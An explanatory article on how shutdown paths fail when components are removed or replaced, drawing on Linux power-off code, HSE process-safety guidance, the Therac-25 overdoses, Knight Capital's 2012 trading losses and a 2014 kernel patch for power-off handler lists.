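# Keeping a working shutdown path when safety components are removed or replaced

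## What a shutdown path is and how it can be lost

A shutdown path is everything that must work, from the command to the final effect, for a system to stop. On a machine tool, the path includes the stop button, the wiring, a relay or program that reacts to the signal, a switch that can interrupt the motor current, and the motor, which has to come to rest. If any part of this path is missing, pressing the button won't stop the machine.

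People who maintain or upgrade a system can break its shutdown path without touching the stop button. They may unload software, swap a part or install a new version without realizing that the stop depended on what they removed or replaced. The system keeps working normally, so nobody learns of the loss until someone needs the stop. This has happened with radiation therapy machines and share-trading software, and the developers of the Linux operating system have spent years repairing the code that switches a computer off. Since 2025 it has also become a practical question for AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps, because the ordinary software that runs them changes often.

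### The chain from command to effect

The chain generally has five links: a command, a decision to act on it, software or wiring that carries out the decision, an actuator (the part that does the physical work), and the final effect. Automatic trips in chemical plants are chains of this kind, and they shut a process down when a measurement leaves its safe range. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides a trip into sensors, logic, actuators and utilities (supplies such as electricity and compressed air) in its guidance *Control systems*. Every element that the safety function needs, including utilities, counts as part of the safety system.

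The shutdown path includes the operator when the stop depends on a person acting. HSE puts the chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at about one in ten in a well-designed system, and at one in a hundred at best. It also describes actuators, at the far end of the path, as frequently the most unreliable part of the tripping process. A test that covers only the logic therefore misses two of the most likely points of failure.

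### An ordinary computer told to power off

On most Linux computers, the first process is a service manager called systemd, which starts and stops the others. The Linux manual's *systemd-poweroff.service(8)* describes what happens when someone types `poweroff`. A small separate program, `systemd-shutdown`, replaces systemd. It unmounts the remaining file systems or at least makes them read-only, detaches the disks and kills the remaining processes. It also runs every program in a certain directory and waits for them to finish, so a slow program there delays the shutdown.

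The request then passes to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware. In a 2025 version of the Linux kernel, the code in *linux/kernel/reboot.c* rejects the request unless the caller has the necessary privilege and supplies two fixed "magic" numbers, a precaution against switching the machine off by mistake. The kernel then checks whether a function that can cut the power is registered. If none is, it turns the request into a halt. Otherwise, it shuts down the devices, moves its own work onto a single processor, prints "Power down" and calls the machine-specific code. On a typical board, that code writes a value to a power-management chip, which cuts the supply. The chip is the actuator, and a board without power is the final effect.

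The kernel prints "Power down" before the power goes off, so the message shows that the command got nearly to the end of the chain, but not that the power was cut. HSE asks that a protection system indicate both that a demand has occurred and that the necessary actions have followed. The kernel's message indicates only the demand. A computer without power cannot print anything, so confirmation that the power is off has to come from outside it, for instance from a meter on the supply.

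Halt, power-off and restart are three different outcomes. According to the Linux manual page *reboot(2)*, a halt stops the system and leaves it stopped, a power-off stops it and removes all power "if possible", and a restart starts it again immediately. On ARM machines, a halt stops every processor but one and leaves that one running an empty loop, with the power still on. The three outcomes also use different code, and the kernel keeps separate lists of functions for restarting and powering off. A machine can therefore restart reliably but be unable to power itself off, so a successful restart test is weak evidence that power-off works.

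### How the kernel finds the last function

The last step of a shutdown depends on the chip, so the kernel's general code cannot contain it for every machine. A driver, a program that operates one particular kind of hardware, supplies this step. Many drivers are kernel modules, pieces of operating-system code that an administrator can load and unload while the system runs. Unloading such a driver can therefore remove the code for the last step of a shutdown from a running machine.

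The kernel needs the address of a driver's code to run it. A function pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of a function, which is a named block of instructions. Older Linux kernel code for MIPS processors had three function pointers, one each for restart, halt and power-off. According to a comment in the code, there were too many MIPS machines to handle in a generic way. Each machine's own code filled in the addresses, and the general code called whatever address it found there.

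A handler is a function that a component registers so that the kernel will call it when some event occurs. A power-off handler performs the last step of switching the machine off. For a long time, Linux relied on a single pointer to this handler. It now also has a handler list, which can hold several handlers that the kernel calls in order of priority until one works.

Modules can be loaded or unloaded at any moment, including during shutdown. This can cause a race, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap in time. The usual remedy is a lock, which stops two operations from changing the same data at once, but only if both use it. The kernel takes a lock before it halts, powers off or restarts, so two such commands cannot run together. But it checks for a power-off handler just before taking this lock, and the function that removes a handler does not take the lock at all. If a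 module removed the only handler between the check and the final call, the kernel would go through the whole power-off sequence and have no handler to call at the end. The risk is small in practice, because the window is short and little else is still running in an orderly shutdown, but it shows that having a lock does not by itself make the shutdown path safe.

### Four ways in which a change breaks the path

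A change can erase the entry for the stop function, so that the function still exists but the system can no longer find it. In a kernel, a module may clear a pointer when it is removed, even though another driver has since put its own address there. This is the easiest loss to detect because a program can test for an empty entry, as Linux does before it falls back to a halt. For years, Linux did not tell the user that it had fallen back. Lee (2023), in *[PATCH v2] kernel/reboot*, pointed out that a user who asked for power-off in this situation saw only "System halted", and proposed the message that the kernel now prints: "Power off not available: System halted instead".

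In other cases the entry remains but points to code or data that is no longer in memory. Programmers call such an entry a dangling pointer. The kernel's test does not catch it, because the test only checks that an entry exists. What the call then does depends on what now occupies that part of memory. A likely result is a crash, which stops the computer from working but leaves its power on.

The stop function may also be intact but fail because something it depends on is gone, just as a fire hose fails if a contractor has closed the valve that feeds it. This can happen with systemd on Linux. After an upgrade, the first process may still depend on libraries (shared files of code) that the upgrade has removed. This keeps the file system busy, so the system cannot make the disk read-only for a clean stop. The Linux manual therefore calls it necessary to keep the shutdown code in a separate program.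 The general remedy is to give the stopping code as few dependencies as possible on the parts that people replace.

Finally, a replacement may keep the old name but behave differently. For example, a new wall switch marked "workshop" might cut only the lights, when the old one also cut the saw. The command `halt` has changed in this way. According to the Linux manual's *poweroff(8)*, `halt` switched the machine off on many older SysV systems, just as `poweroff` did, but under systemd it stops the machine and leaves the power on. A maintenance script written for the older behaviour would still run without an error, but it would leave the machines powered on.

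Moving a program can have the same effect as replacing one. Linux containers confine a group of processes to a compartment with its own process numbering. Since Linux 3.4, a power-off request from inside such a compartment ends the compartment's first process and leaves the computer running. A program that used to switch off its own machine would therefore switch off only the container after being moved into one. Testing whether an entry is present cannot find this kind of loss, because nothing is missing, so somebody has to compare the actual effect with the intended one. In its guidance on spare parts, HSE asks plants to guard against the physical equivalent by marking similar parts so that nobody fits one in place of another.

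### Why nobody notices

Most shutdown paths are used too rarely for a fault to be noticed quickly. A server may run for a year without anyone switching it off. Its normal work never calls the power-off handler, so if the handler is lost during that year, users and monitoring programs will see no change. If a laptop's owner switches it off every evening, the same fault shows up that night.

A dormant failure is a fault in a protective function that stays hidden until the function is needed or tested. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* distinguishes between safe and dangerous component failures. Safe failures may stop the plant unnecessarily, which reveals them. Dangerous failures may prevent the plant from stopping when it needs to, and they remain undetected unless automatic diagnostics reveal them. The chance that an undetected dangerous failure is present grows with time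 until a test finds it and someone repairs it, and engineers use that growth to calculate test intervals.

HSE's account of growing risk concerns random component failures, but a change that removes a shutdown path does so immediately. A plant that tests its stops every January and replaces a controller in February could run for eleven months without a working stop, even if the January test was perfect. HSE therefore asks for a proof test, a deliberate exercise of the protective function, after maintenance as well as at intervals, and for verification of the safety function after a modification.

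HSE's inspectors have found that periodic tests sometimes miss failures, and the guidance lists reasons. Some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions, cannot survive a test. Others cannot be reached while the process runs, or testing them would expose workers to pressure or toxic material. Some methods test only one of two redundant channels. Power-off is also hard to test, because the only complete test switches the machine off and interrupts whatever it was doing. HSE asks for end-to-end tests under the conditions of a real trip, rather than tests that stop before the last step.

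Continuous monitoring helps between tests if it measures the right quantity. HSE's example is a stirred chemical reactor, where the stirring helps to carry heat away. If the blades fall off, a shaft-speed sensor still gives a normal reading, but a torque sensor reveals the loss because a bare shaft turns too easily. The kernel's test for a power-off entry is like the speed sensor in that it is easy to run and worth having, but measures the ability to stop only indirectly.

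### Stopping on command and stopping on loss

All the arrangements described for Linux can stop the system only if the command arrives, the handler exists and the chip responds. The opposite design lets a system run only while a certain component works. Many lawnmowers, for example, run only while the user holds a lever against the handle. In a chemical plant, air pressure may hold a valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes when the air or the control signal fails. HSE recommends this "fail-safe" principle for actuators, and calls the matching arrangement for switches "de-energise to trip". Software can do the same with a lease, which is permission to run that expires unless another program renews it.

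This design reveals several failures that would otherwise stay hidden. A cut wire, an empty air line or a missing controller stops the plant the same day, prompting staff to look for the cause. The design protects less well against replacements that behave differently from the original parts. If a fitter installs a valve without a spring, or a new program renews the lease regardless of the operator's orders, the system keeps running after losing the signal it was meant to depend on. Springs can also stick, so a fail-safe valve still needs testing.

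If losing a part stops the system, a fault in that part can cause an unnecessary stop, which engineers call a spurious trip. On a large site, the disruption can be great. Brightmine's *Lessons from Grangemouth* describes how, on the evening of 29 May 2000, a fault in the power distribution, not in the refining, cut electricity to several substations at a Scottish refinery and chemical complex, and an emergency shutdown of the refinery and chemical plants followed.

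A stopped process is not always safe. HSE's *Electrical power systems* advises that large chemical processes should fail to a safe state when they lose power, but acknowledges that some need power to stay safe. A reaction that produces its own heat can run away if stirring or cooling stops. Such a process needs active protection, such as injecting a chemical that slows the reaction, which also depends on supplies that can fail.

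Repeated unwanted stops also give operators a reason to override the trip that causes them. If the override stays in place after the fault has gone, the plant has lost a shutdown path. HSE asks sites to authorise, record, monitor and review every override.

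## Two stops lost when equipment and code were replaced, 1982 to 2012

In late 1982 AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treats cancer with radiation. Its designers had replaced some of an earlier model's protective hardware with software. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. In 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after an incomplete software update activated old code whose stopping function no longer worked. In both cases the weakness had existed for years before it caused harm.

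### The Therac-25 and the interlocks of its predecessor

No official body investigated the Therac-25 accidents as a whole, so only partial information exists on how AECL developed the software (Leveson, *Medical Devices*). The fullest account is *An Investigation of Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, government files and letters.

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. In a third position, the turntable held a mirror in the beam's path so that staff could line up the patient using an ordinary light. The beam was never supposed to come on in that position.

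An interlock is a device that blocks an action until a condition is met, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open. The Therac-20, the earlier model, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored how the machine spread the electron beam. Its hardware could run without the computer, which only added convenience. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and decided not to duplicate all of these protections.

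AECL's March 1983 safety analysis apparently left out the software. It assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors, and it excluded any that remained. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

The two models shared some software, including at least one serious fault. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays where she meant "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back and corrected the entry. Meanwhile, the software was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for corrections only during the first part of that time. If she finished within the eight seconds, the software kept the operating values for X-rays. A separate routine used the corrected entry to position the turntable. The beam then came on with X-ray settings and the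 turntable positioned for electrons, and the software apparently did not check that the two matched.

The same fault blew fuses on the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped on his machine whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, he experimented and found that certain ways of editing on the console caused this. The fault had been only a nuisance because the machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on.

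Those fuses were evidence that the interlocks were needed, but nobody recognized this until patients had died on the newer machine. Injury records could not have shown the need, because the interlocks had prevented the injuries. Engineers therefore need to know how often a protective device has acted, and why, before they remove it. Leveson and Turner link the shared fault only to the two Tyler accidents, so the comparison does not prove that the older hardware would have prevented all six accidents.

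### A safety check that the software skipped once in 256 passes

A different fault caused the last accident, at Yakima in Washington State, by directly disabling a software interlock. Before each treatment, a set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for everything to be ready. Each pass added one to a variable named Class3. A second routine, running alongside, checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. If the position was wrong, this routine set a fault mark that kept the beam off.

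Class3 occupied one byte of memory, so it could hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Adding one to 255 returned it to zero. This happened on every 256th pass, and on those passes the software did not check the turntable.

On 17 January 1987, the operator at Yakima turned the turntable to the mirror position to check how the patient was lying. He then gave the "set" command, which should have brought the turntable back, while Class3 was zero. No fault mark appeared, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path and no X-ray target. AECL described the repair as simple. The routine now stores a fixed nonzero value in Class3 instead of incrementing it.

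An ordinary test would probably have missed this fault. If a tester deliberately left the turntable in the wrong position and pressed the button at a random moment, the interlock would work 255 times out of 256, so the tester would need about 177 attempts for an even chance of seeing it fail. Factories and hospitals had run these machines for thousands of hours without an accident. In 1987, Ed Miller of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment, and he concluded that designers must prevent the catastrophic result even when such an error occurs.

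### Six overdoses and a late repair

Hospitals installed eleven Therac-25s. A typical single treatment gives about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), and 1,000 rads to the whole body can kill. The doses below are estimates, some from later simulations, because nobody could determine exactly what each patient received.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
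| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Loss of a breast and of the use of one arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; death from cancer in November |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; much lower than in 1987 | Skin grafts, minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; death from complications after five months |
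| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 in AECL's reproduction | Death after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Death from complications in April |

The machine's automatic beam shutoff was too slow. It needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and in simulations of the first Tyler accident the whole overdose lasted less than one second. The operator could not catch the overdose either. Her display showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units she had requested, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine had only "paused", so she could continue by pressing a single key, as she often did after harmless interruptions. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day, and the intercom was broken. She pressed the key, and the patient, who was getting up to find help, received a second shock.

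AECL had an earlier chance to restore independent protection. After the Hamilton accident, a consultant to the clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and the Canadian radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not install it at the time. It suspected a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. After changing the switch arrangement, it claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that this claim was one reason the hospital did not believe its first patient had received an overdose. Four of the six accidents happened after AECL changed the switch arrangement.

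The final repair, in 1987, added a device that senses the turntable's position and a hardware circuit that cuts the beam after a single excessive pulse, independently of the software. In December 1986 the FDA had told AECL to repeat its tests after every software modification. It also insisted on checks that technicians had copied the software exactly, which AECL had not planned.

### Knight Capital's lost counter

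In 2012, an error in copying new code to its servers set off Knight Capital's losses. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's systems and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges. A parent order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten child orders for 100 each. Power Peg, an old feature of SMARS, used a counter as its shutdown path. The counter added up the shares already traded, and when the total reached the size of the parent order, Power Peg stopped sending child orders.

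Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 Knight's programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the program so they could use it for another application. They didn't retest Power Peg. From then on it had no working stop, which nobody noticed because it wasn't in use.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. As a result, the flag triggered the new code on seven servers but still triggered Power Peg on the eighth.

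The trading programme began on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30 with the fault still in place.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

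The eighth server then began sending child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that record did not reach SMARS. In about 45 minutes, the server sent millions of child orders for 212 customer orders, which resulted in about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

Knight's staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

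Restoring the previous version of a program can remove a stop, just as an upgrade can. It is a common emergency measure, usually taken because people believe the old version was safe. Here the old version had been safe only because no order carried the flag. By 1 August customers' orders did carry it, so restoring the old code brought back a dangerous program that would now run.

Knight had no procedure for halting its router, SMARS, when it misbehaved, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. The unwanted shares accumulated in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not linked to any control that could block orders. Monitoring the firm's positions relied entirely on people, using a tool that gave no automatic alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down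 automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, so Knight knew how to build such a stop.

When the orders ended, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The losses nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The orders affected other investors too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading.

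The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier error as too narrow. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

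### Protection that does not share the fault

Engineers call the design of protective systems functional safety. Its main standards are IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general, and IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to the process industry. Britain's HSE treats both as good practice.

The first principle is that a machine's stop should be independent of its normal control, so that whatever breaks the control does not also break the stop. HSE asks designers to look beyond the device itself, because two protective systems can fail together if they share a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance procedure. Where two programmable systems protect against the same hazard, HSE asks that they differ enough in technology, construction, manufacturer or software.

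The single-pulse circuit on the Therac-25 met this requirement for many software faults at once. Because it measured the beam, it did not need to detect a rolled-over counter or a missed correction. A separate program between SMARS and the exchanges could have done the same for Knight by comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones and blocking the excess. The SEC listed that comparison among the missing controls. Knight's eight servers gave no such protection because they shared the work of one program, and the rollback spread the fault to all of them.

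A stop in a separate box may still not be independent. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective published thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes that software often controls the remaining hardware backups. If the same program runs the machine and can switch off the backup, one programming error can make the machine malfunction and disable the backup.

A second, independent protection looks superfluous for as long as the first one works, so how rarely it acts is a poor measure of its value. The usual objection to adding one is that it costs money and seems to duplicate existing protection. AECL made this argument when a Vancouver clinic added its own interlock to its Therac-25, and called the device redundant. Users of the machine disagreed, and the later accident at Yakima supports them.

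### Keeping track of changes and bypasses

A change can also remove independent protection, so safety regulators ask for a procedure called management of change. One person describes the proposed change, another judges what it could affect, and the work is not complete until a test shows that the protection still operates. HSE's *Discipline guidance* (2006) tells inspectors to check that a site's procedures cover changes to its safety systems. Further HSE guidance includes controlling who can access the software functions, since someone with access to the settings can alter a trip without touching any equipment.

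In 2012, such a procedure would have needed to confirm that all eight of Knight's servers held the same code, which a program can do in seconds by comparing the files. Its task in 2005 would have been harder, because the programmers were working on a different application and saw the counter as useful code, not a safety device. A reviewer could have objected only if some record showed that Power Peg's stop depended on the counter.

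Leveson and Turner also recommend recording why designers made their decisions, so that later modifications do not undo them by accident. After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to remove the cap of the cursor key and fix the switch beneath it open with electrical tape. Its letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and the FDA demanded a new notice. Without that explanation, an operator who had never heard of the overdoses might well see the tape as an annoyance and remove it.

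Plants need similar records of bypasses, or overrides. A technician may disable a trip to repair a sensor while the plant keeps running. The model safety report in HSE's *Discipline guidance* includes a place for details of any bypassing during maintenance and any additional precautions. A usable record also needs the time the bypass ends and the name of the person who will check that it has ended. The Tyler clinic had a similar gap and no such record. It kept treating patients while both links to the treatment room were out of action, without a substitute for either.

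### How often to test a stop

A proof test limits how long a dormant failure can last. To calculate the effect, suppose that a stop fails at a constant average rate of λ times per year and that each failure stays hidden until the next test. Suppose also that each test finds every failure and that staff repair the stop at once.

Just after a test the stop works. After a time t, the probability that it has broken is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. During an interval of length T between tests, this probability climbs in almost a straight line from zero to λT. Its average is therefore half the final value:

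average unavailability = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Golay (2005) derives this result in the same way in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* takes it from the British edition of IEC 61508.

Suppose a stop fails on average once in ten years, so λ is 0.1 per year. With yearly tests, the average unavailability is 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. If emergencies come at random times, the stop will be broken in about one in twenty of them. With monthly tests, the average unavailability is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.4%. The approximation is good at this scale; the exact average for yearly tests is 4.8%.

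HSE restricts the formula to stops that people rarely need, meaning systems with no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands for each proof test. If emergencies happen more often than tests, people are likely to discover a failure during an emergency before a test can reveal it.

Testing also has drawbacks that the simple formula leaves out. Golay lists wear, damage during inspection, and mistakes in putting equipment back into service, including removing the wrong component. In one of his examples, a component that fails on average once every 10,000 hours is tested every 1,000 hours and is unavailable 5% of the time. If each test takes the component out of service for 25 hours, and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair, the total rises to about 7%. With these numbers, the best interval is about 716 hours, and testing more often than that increases unavailability.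 The best interval is much shorter for a software stop that a team can test in minutes.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that a test finds every failure. HSE gives the example of a valve that can fail in four ways, at a combined rate of 0.016 failures a year. With a full test only every four years, its average unavailability is 3.2%. Moving the valve part of the way every three months reveals two of the four kinds of failure and reduces the figure to 1.5%. Even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%, because only the full test every four years would reveal the other two kinds. The figures are illustrative, but in general, once a team tests one part of a stop often enough, nearly all the remaining risk is in the parts it does not test.

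### Why tests must follow changes

The failure rate λ covers only random failures. Power Peg's counter stopped working the day someone moved it, not because it wore out. For losses of this kind, the number of changes since the last test matters more than the number of months.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each change to a system has a 1% probability of breaking its shutdown path. Assume that the changes are independent, meaning that whether one breaks the path has no bearing on whether another does, and that no later change repairs the path by accident. The path survives one change with probability 0.99 and survives 50 changes with probability 0.99^50, about 0.61. After 50 untested changes, the probability that the path is broken is

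1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

If the 50 changes come at regular intervals over a year and the team tests the stop only at the end, the path is unavailable for about 22% of the year on average. In the earlier example, the same yearly test limited unavailability from random failures to 5%. A team that tests the whole path after every change, and repairs any fault before putting the system back to work, eliminates the unavailability caused by changes.

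The 39% figure assumes that breakages are independent, but they may cluster, for instance when one release contains several related edits by a programmer who misunderstood a function. For the same average risk per change, clustering makes the probability of at least one breakage lower than 39%. The 1% figure is also a guess, and a team that has never tested its stop after a change has no data to correct it.

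Testing after changes also requires someone to decide what counts as a change to the stop. A rule that covered only changes to Power Peg would probably have missed the 2005 edit, which had a different purpose. The FDA's demand that AECL test every software modification was broad enough to catch such edits, but it would have meant running many tests that found nothing. Few people would schedule a test of a feature that nobody uses, so neither rule helps much with abandoned code such as Power Peg, which Knight left in place for nine years.

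## Linux power-off through a single pointer, and the rejected alternative of 2014

Unloading a driver could leave a Linux machine unable to power off, even if another loaded driver could have done the job. This happened because the kernel stored the address of only one power-off handler, in a global variable called `pm_power_off` that any part of the kernel could read or overwrite. In 2014 the kernel developer Guenter Roeck proposed replacing the variable with a list of handlers. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and decides what enters its main version, doubted that the code made sense, and Roeck gave up the project five days later.

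Kernel developers propose changes by emailing patches, which list the lines to remove and add, and they argue about them on public mailing lists. A subject line such as `[PATCH v5 00/48]` marks the cover letter for the fifth version of a set of 48 patches. The whole dispute over power-off, including the code, is on record in these emails.

### One variable for the whole machine

A driver that could switch the machine off wrote the address of its own function into the pointer `pm_power_off` as it loaded. At the end of a shutdown, the kernel ran `machine_power_off`, which has a separate version for each processor family, and this called the function at that address. The version for Motorola 68000 processors, which appears in Roeck (2014), *[PATCH 01/44] kernel*, called the function if the pointer wasn't empty, then looped forever. If the pointer was empty, it only looped, leaving the power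 on.

Other code also tested the pointer. When memory chips overheated, one memory-controller driver powered the machine off if `pm_power_off` contained an address and restarted it if not. A driver that emptied the pointer could therefore turn an emergency power-off into a restart, and the hot board would keep drawing current.

In November 2014, Roeck, in *Re: [PATCH v5 00/48] kernel* (2014), counted 146 lines of kernel code that assigned a value to the pointer. The developers' working copy of the next release had 150, and a pending patch for PowerPC processors would have added 21 more. These lines followed no common rule. Some drivers checked the pointer before writing to it, and others just overwrote it. On unloading, some set it to NULL (the value that marks a pointer as empty), some restored the value they had found, and some left it alone.

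### Two drivers and one pointer

Suppose a board has two ways to cut its power. Driver A operates a power-management chip, driver B operates a separate controller, and both are modules. A loads first and unloads first. The table shows which driver's address the pointer holds after each event, for each of the three habits.

| Event | Drivers set the pointer to NULL on unloading | Drivers restore the value they found | Drivers leave the pointer alone |
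|---|---|---|---|
| A loads | A | A | A |
| B loads | B | B | B |
| A unloads | empty | empty | B |
| B unloads | empty | A (dangling) | B (dangling) |

If drivers set the pointer to NULL when they unload, unloading A erases B's address, which replaced A's when B loaded. B is still loaded and its controller still works, but the kernel no longer has the address of B's function, so it halts the machine instead of powering it off. B does not write its address again, because drivers do that only when they load. Unloading B first causes the same problem, because B clears the pointer while A is still loaded and able to power off the machine.

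Each driver could save the old pointer value when it loads and restore it when it unloads, but this works only if the last driver to load is the first to unload. In that case, B restores A's address, and A later restores the original empty value. If A unloads first, it restores the empty value, and B's function is lost just as before. When B then unloads, it restores A's address, although A's code is no longer in memory. The kernel's test for an empty pointer does not catch this dangling pointer.

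B cannot tell that its saved value is out of date, because the pointer has no record of its owner. A guarded clear, in which A first checks that the address is its own, would have preserved B's entry when A unloaded, but B would still have restored A's address at the last step.

Drivers that set the pointer and never changed it again did the least harm when it held another driver's address. But if such a driver unloaded while the pointer still held its own address, the pointer was left dangling.

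The covering letter for the fifth version, *[PATCH v5 00/48] kernel* (2014), Roeck, describes the first of these sequences in one sentence, saying that removing a module could reset the pointer and leave the system with no way to remove power. Roeck presented this as a possibility and named no machine on which it had happened. He also described having several power-off methods on one machine as possible "at least in theory". The case for the change rested on reading the code, which is how one would expect to find a dormant failure like this, but it gave his critics no actual failure to account for.

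Power-off can also fail if an administrator unloads B on one processor while another is carrying out the last step of the power-off. B may already have closed the connection to its controller when the kernel calls B's function, which then tries to use the closed connection. Or the kernel may read the function's address just before B clears the pointer, and jump to it just after B's code has left memory. Clearing the pointer promptly shortens the dangerous interval but can't remove it, because the kernel reads the address and calls the function in separate steps.

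There was also no single place to put a lock against this race, because drivers assigned the pointer directly in about 146 places instead of calling a shared function that could have taken the lock.

### A list of handlers in order of priority

Roeck's replacement gave every driver its own entry in a list. To register, a driver filled in a record with the address of its handler, a priority, and the address of the next record. The kernel stored only the address of the first record and followed the links to find the others.

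The registration function searched the list from the top for the first record with a lower priority than the new one, and inserted the new record in front of it. Records with equal priority therefore stayed in the order they registered. Suppose a fallback handler registers with priority 0, then A with 128, then a third driver with 192, and finally B with 128. The kernel would call the third driver first, then A, then B, then the fallback.

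To unregister, a driver passed its own record to the kernel. The kernel searched the list for that record and removed it by joining its two neighbours, or returned an error if the record wasn't there. This solved the problem of A and B, because unloading A removed only A's record, and B moved up the list.

Priorities ran from 0 to 255, with five named levels. The descriptions below use the numbers from the fifth version of the patch and the fuller explanations from the sixth, Roeck's *[PATCH v6 01/48] kernel* (2014).

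| Level | Number | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 0 | Last resort, such as a handler that only stops the processor or loops forever |
| Low | 64 | Backup in case the main handler fails |
| Default | 128 | A handler that can power off the entire system, or the only one expected |
| High | 192 | The preferred handler where several may exist |
| Highest | 255 | Runs before all others |

Roeck (2014) used the code for ACPI, the firmware interface through which most PCs switch off, as an example of how drivers should choose a priority. He gave that code a priority of 192 because it deliberately overrode any existing handler.

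The kernel called the handlers one after another. They returned no result and needed none, because a handler that succeeded cut power to the processor running it. If a call returned, the handler had failed, and the kernel called the next one. This provided a fallback only when a handler failed by returning. A handler that hung kept all later ones from running, so handlers that loop forever belonged at level 0.

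The fallback also doesn't help when a handler works but does something other than power off the whole machine. Roeck's letter mentioned mechanisms that cut power only to the processor card, and others that restart the machine or drop it into a simple monitor program. If one of these runs first, the kernel can't go on to the next handler, and some or all of the board stays on. The order of the list therefore matters even with the fallback.

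Two more functions covered common cases. Code built permanently into the kernel could use a simplified version that accepted a single handler and refused a second, with a warning that named both. Drivers could use a "managed" version, which made the kernel remove the record automatically when it detached the device. This mattered because the record lay in the driver's own memory. A driver that unloaded without unregistering would leave a dangling entry in the middle of the list, and the kernel could lose every handler after it because the link to the next record would also be gone.

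### Why the traversal took no lock

Roeck changed the locking twice. His first version used atomic notifier chains, an existing kernel list type whose functions must not wait. According to the version history in *[PATCH v6 00/48] kernel* (Roeck, 2014), he abandoned these in version 2 because some power-off handlers need interrupts enabled. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes the processor pause its current work. For example, a handler that commands a power chip over a slow serial connection may have to wait for an interrupt confirming that the message was sent.

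Version 2 protected the list with a spinlock, a lock that a waiting processor keeps trying to acquire. In version 3, Roeck stopped holding any lock while the handlers ran. Processor families differed in whether interrupts were on at the end of a shutdown, and he wanted each handler to run under the conditions it was written for. In version 4, he replaced the notifier code with his own list code, derived from it.

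Registering and unregistering took the spinlock and disabled interrupts, but walking the list at power-off deliberately took no lock. Disabling interrupts kept an interrupt from starting an emergency power-off on a processor that was halfway through relinking the list. But it affected only that processor, and another could still be walking the list at that moment.

Roeck acknowledged this in the comment above the traversal. He described a theoretical risk that a handler might be added or removed while the kernel was walking the list, and wrote that "we'll have to accept that risk".

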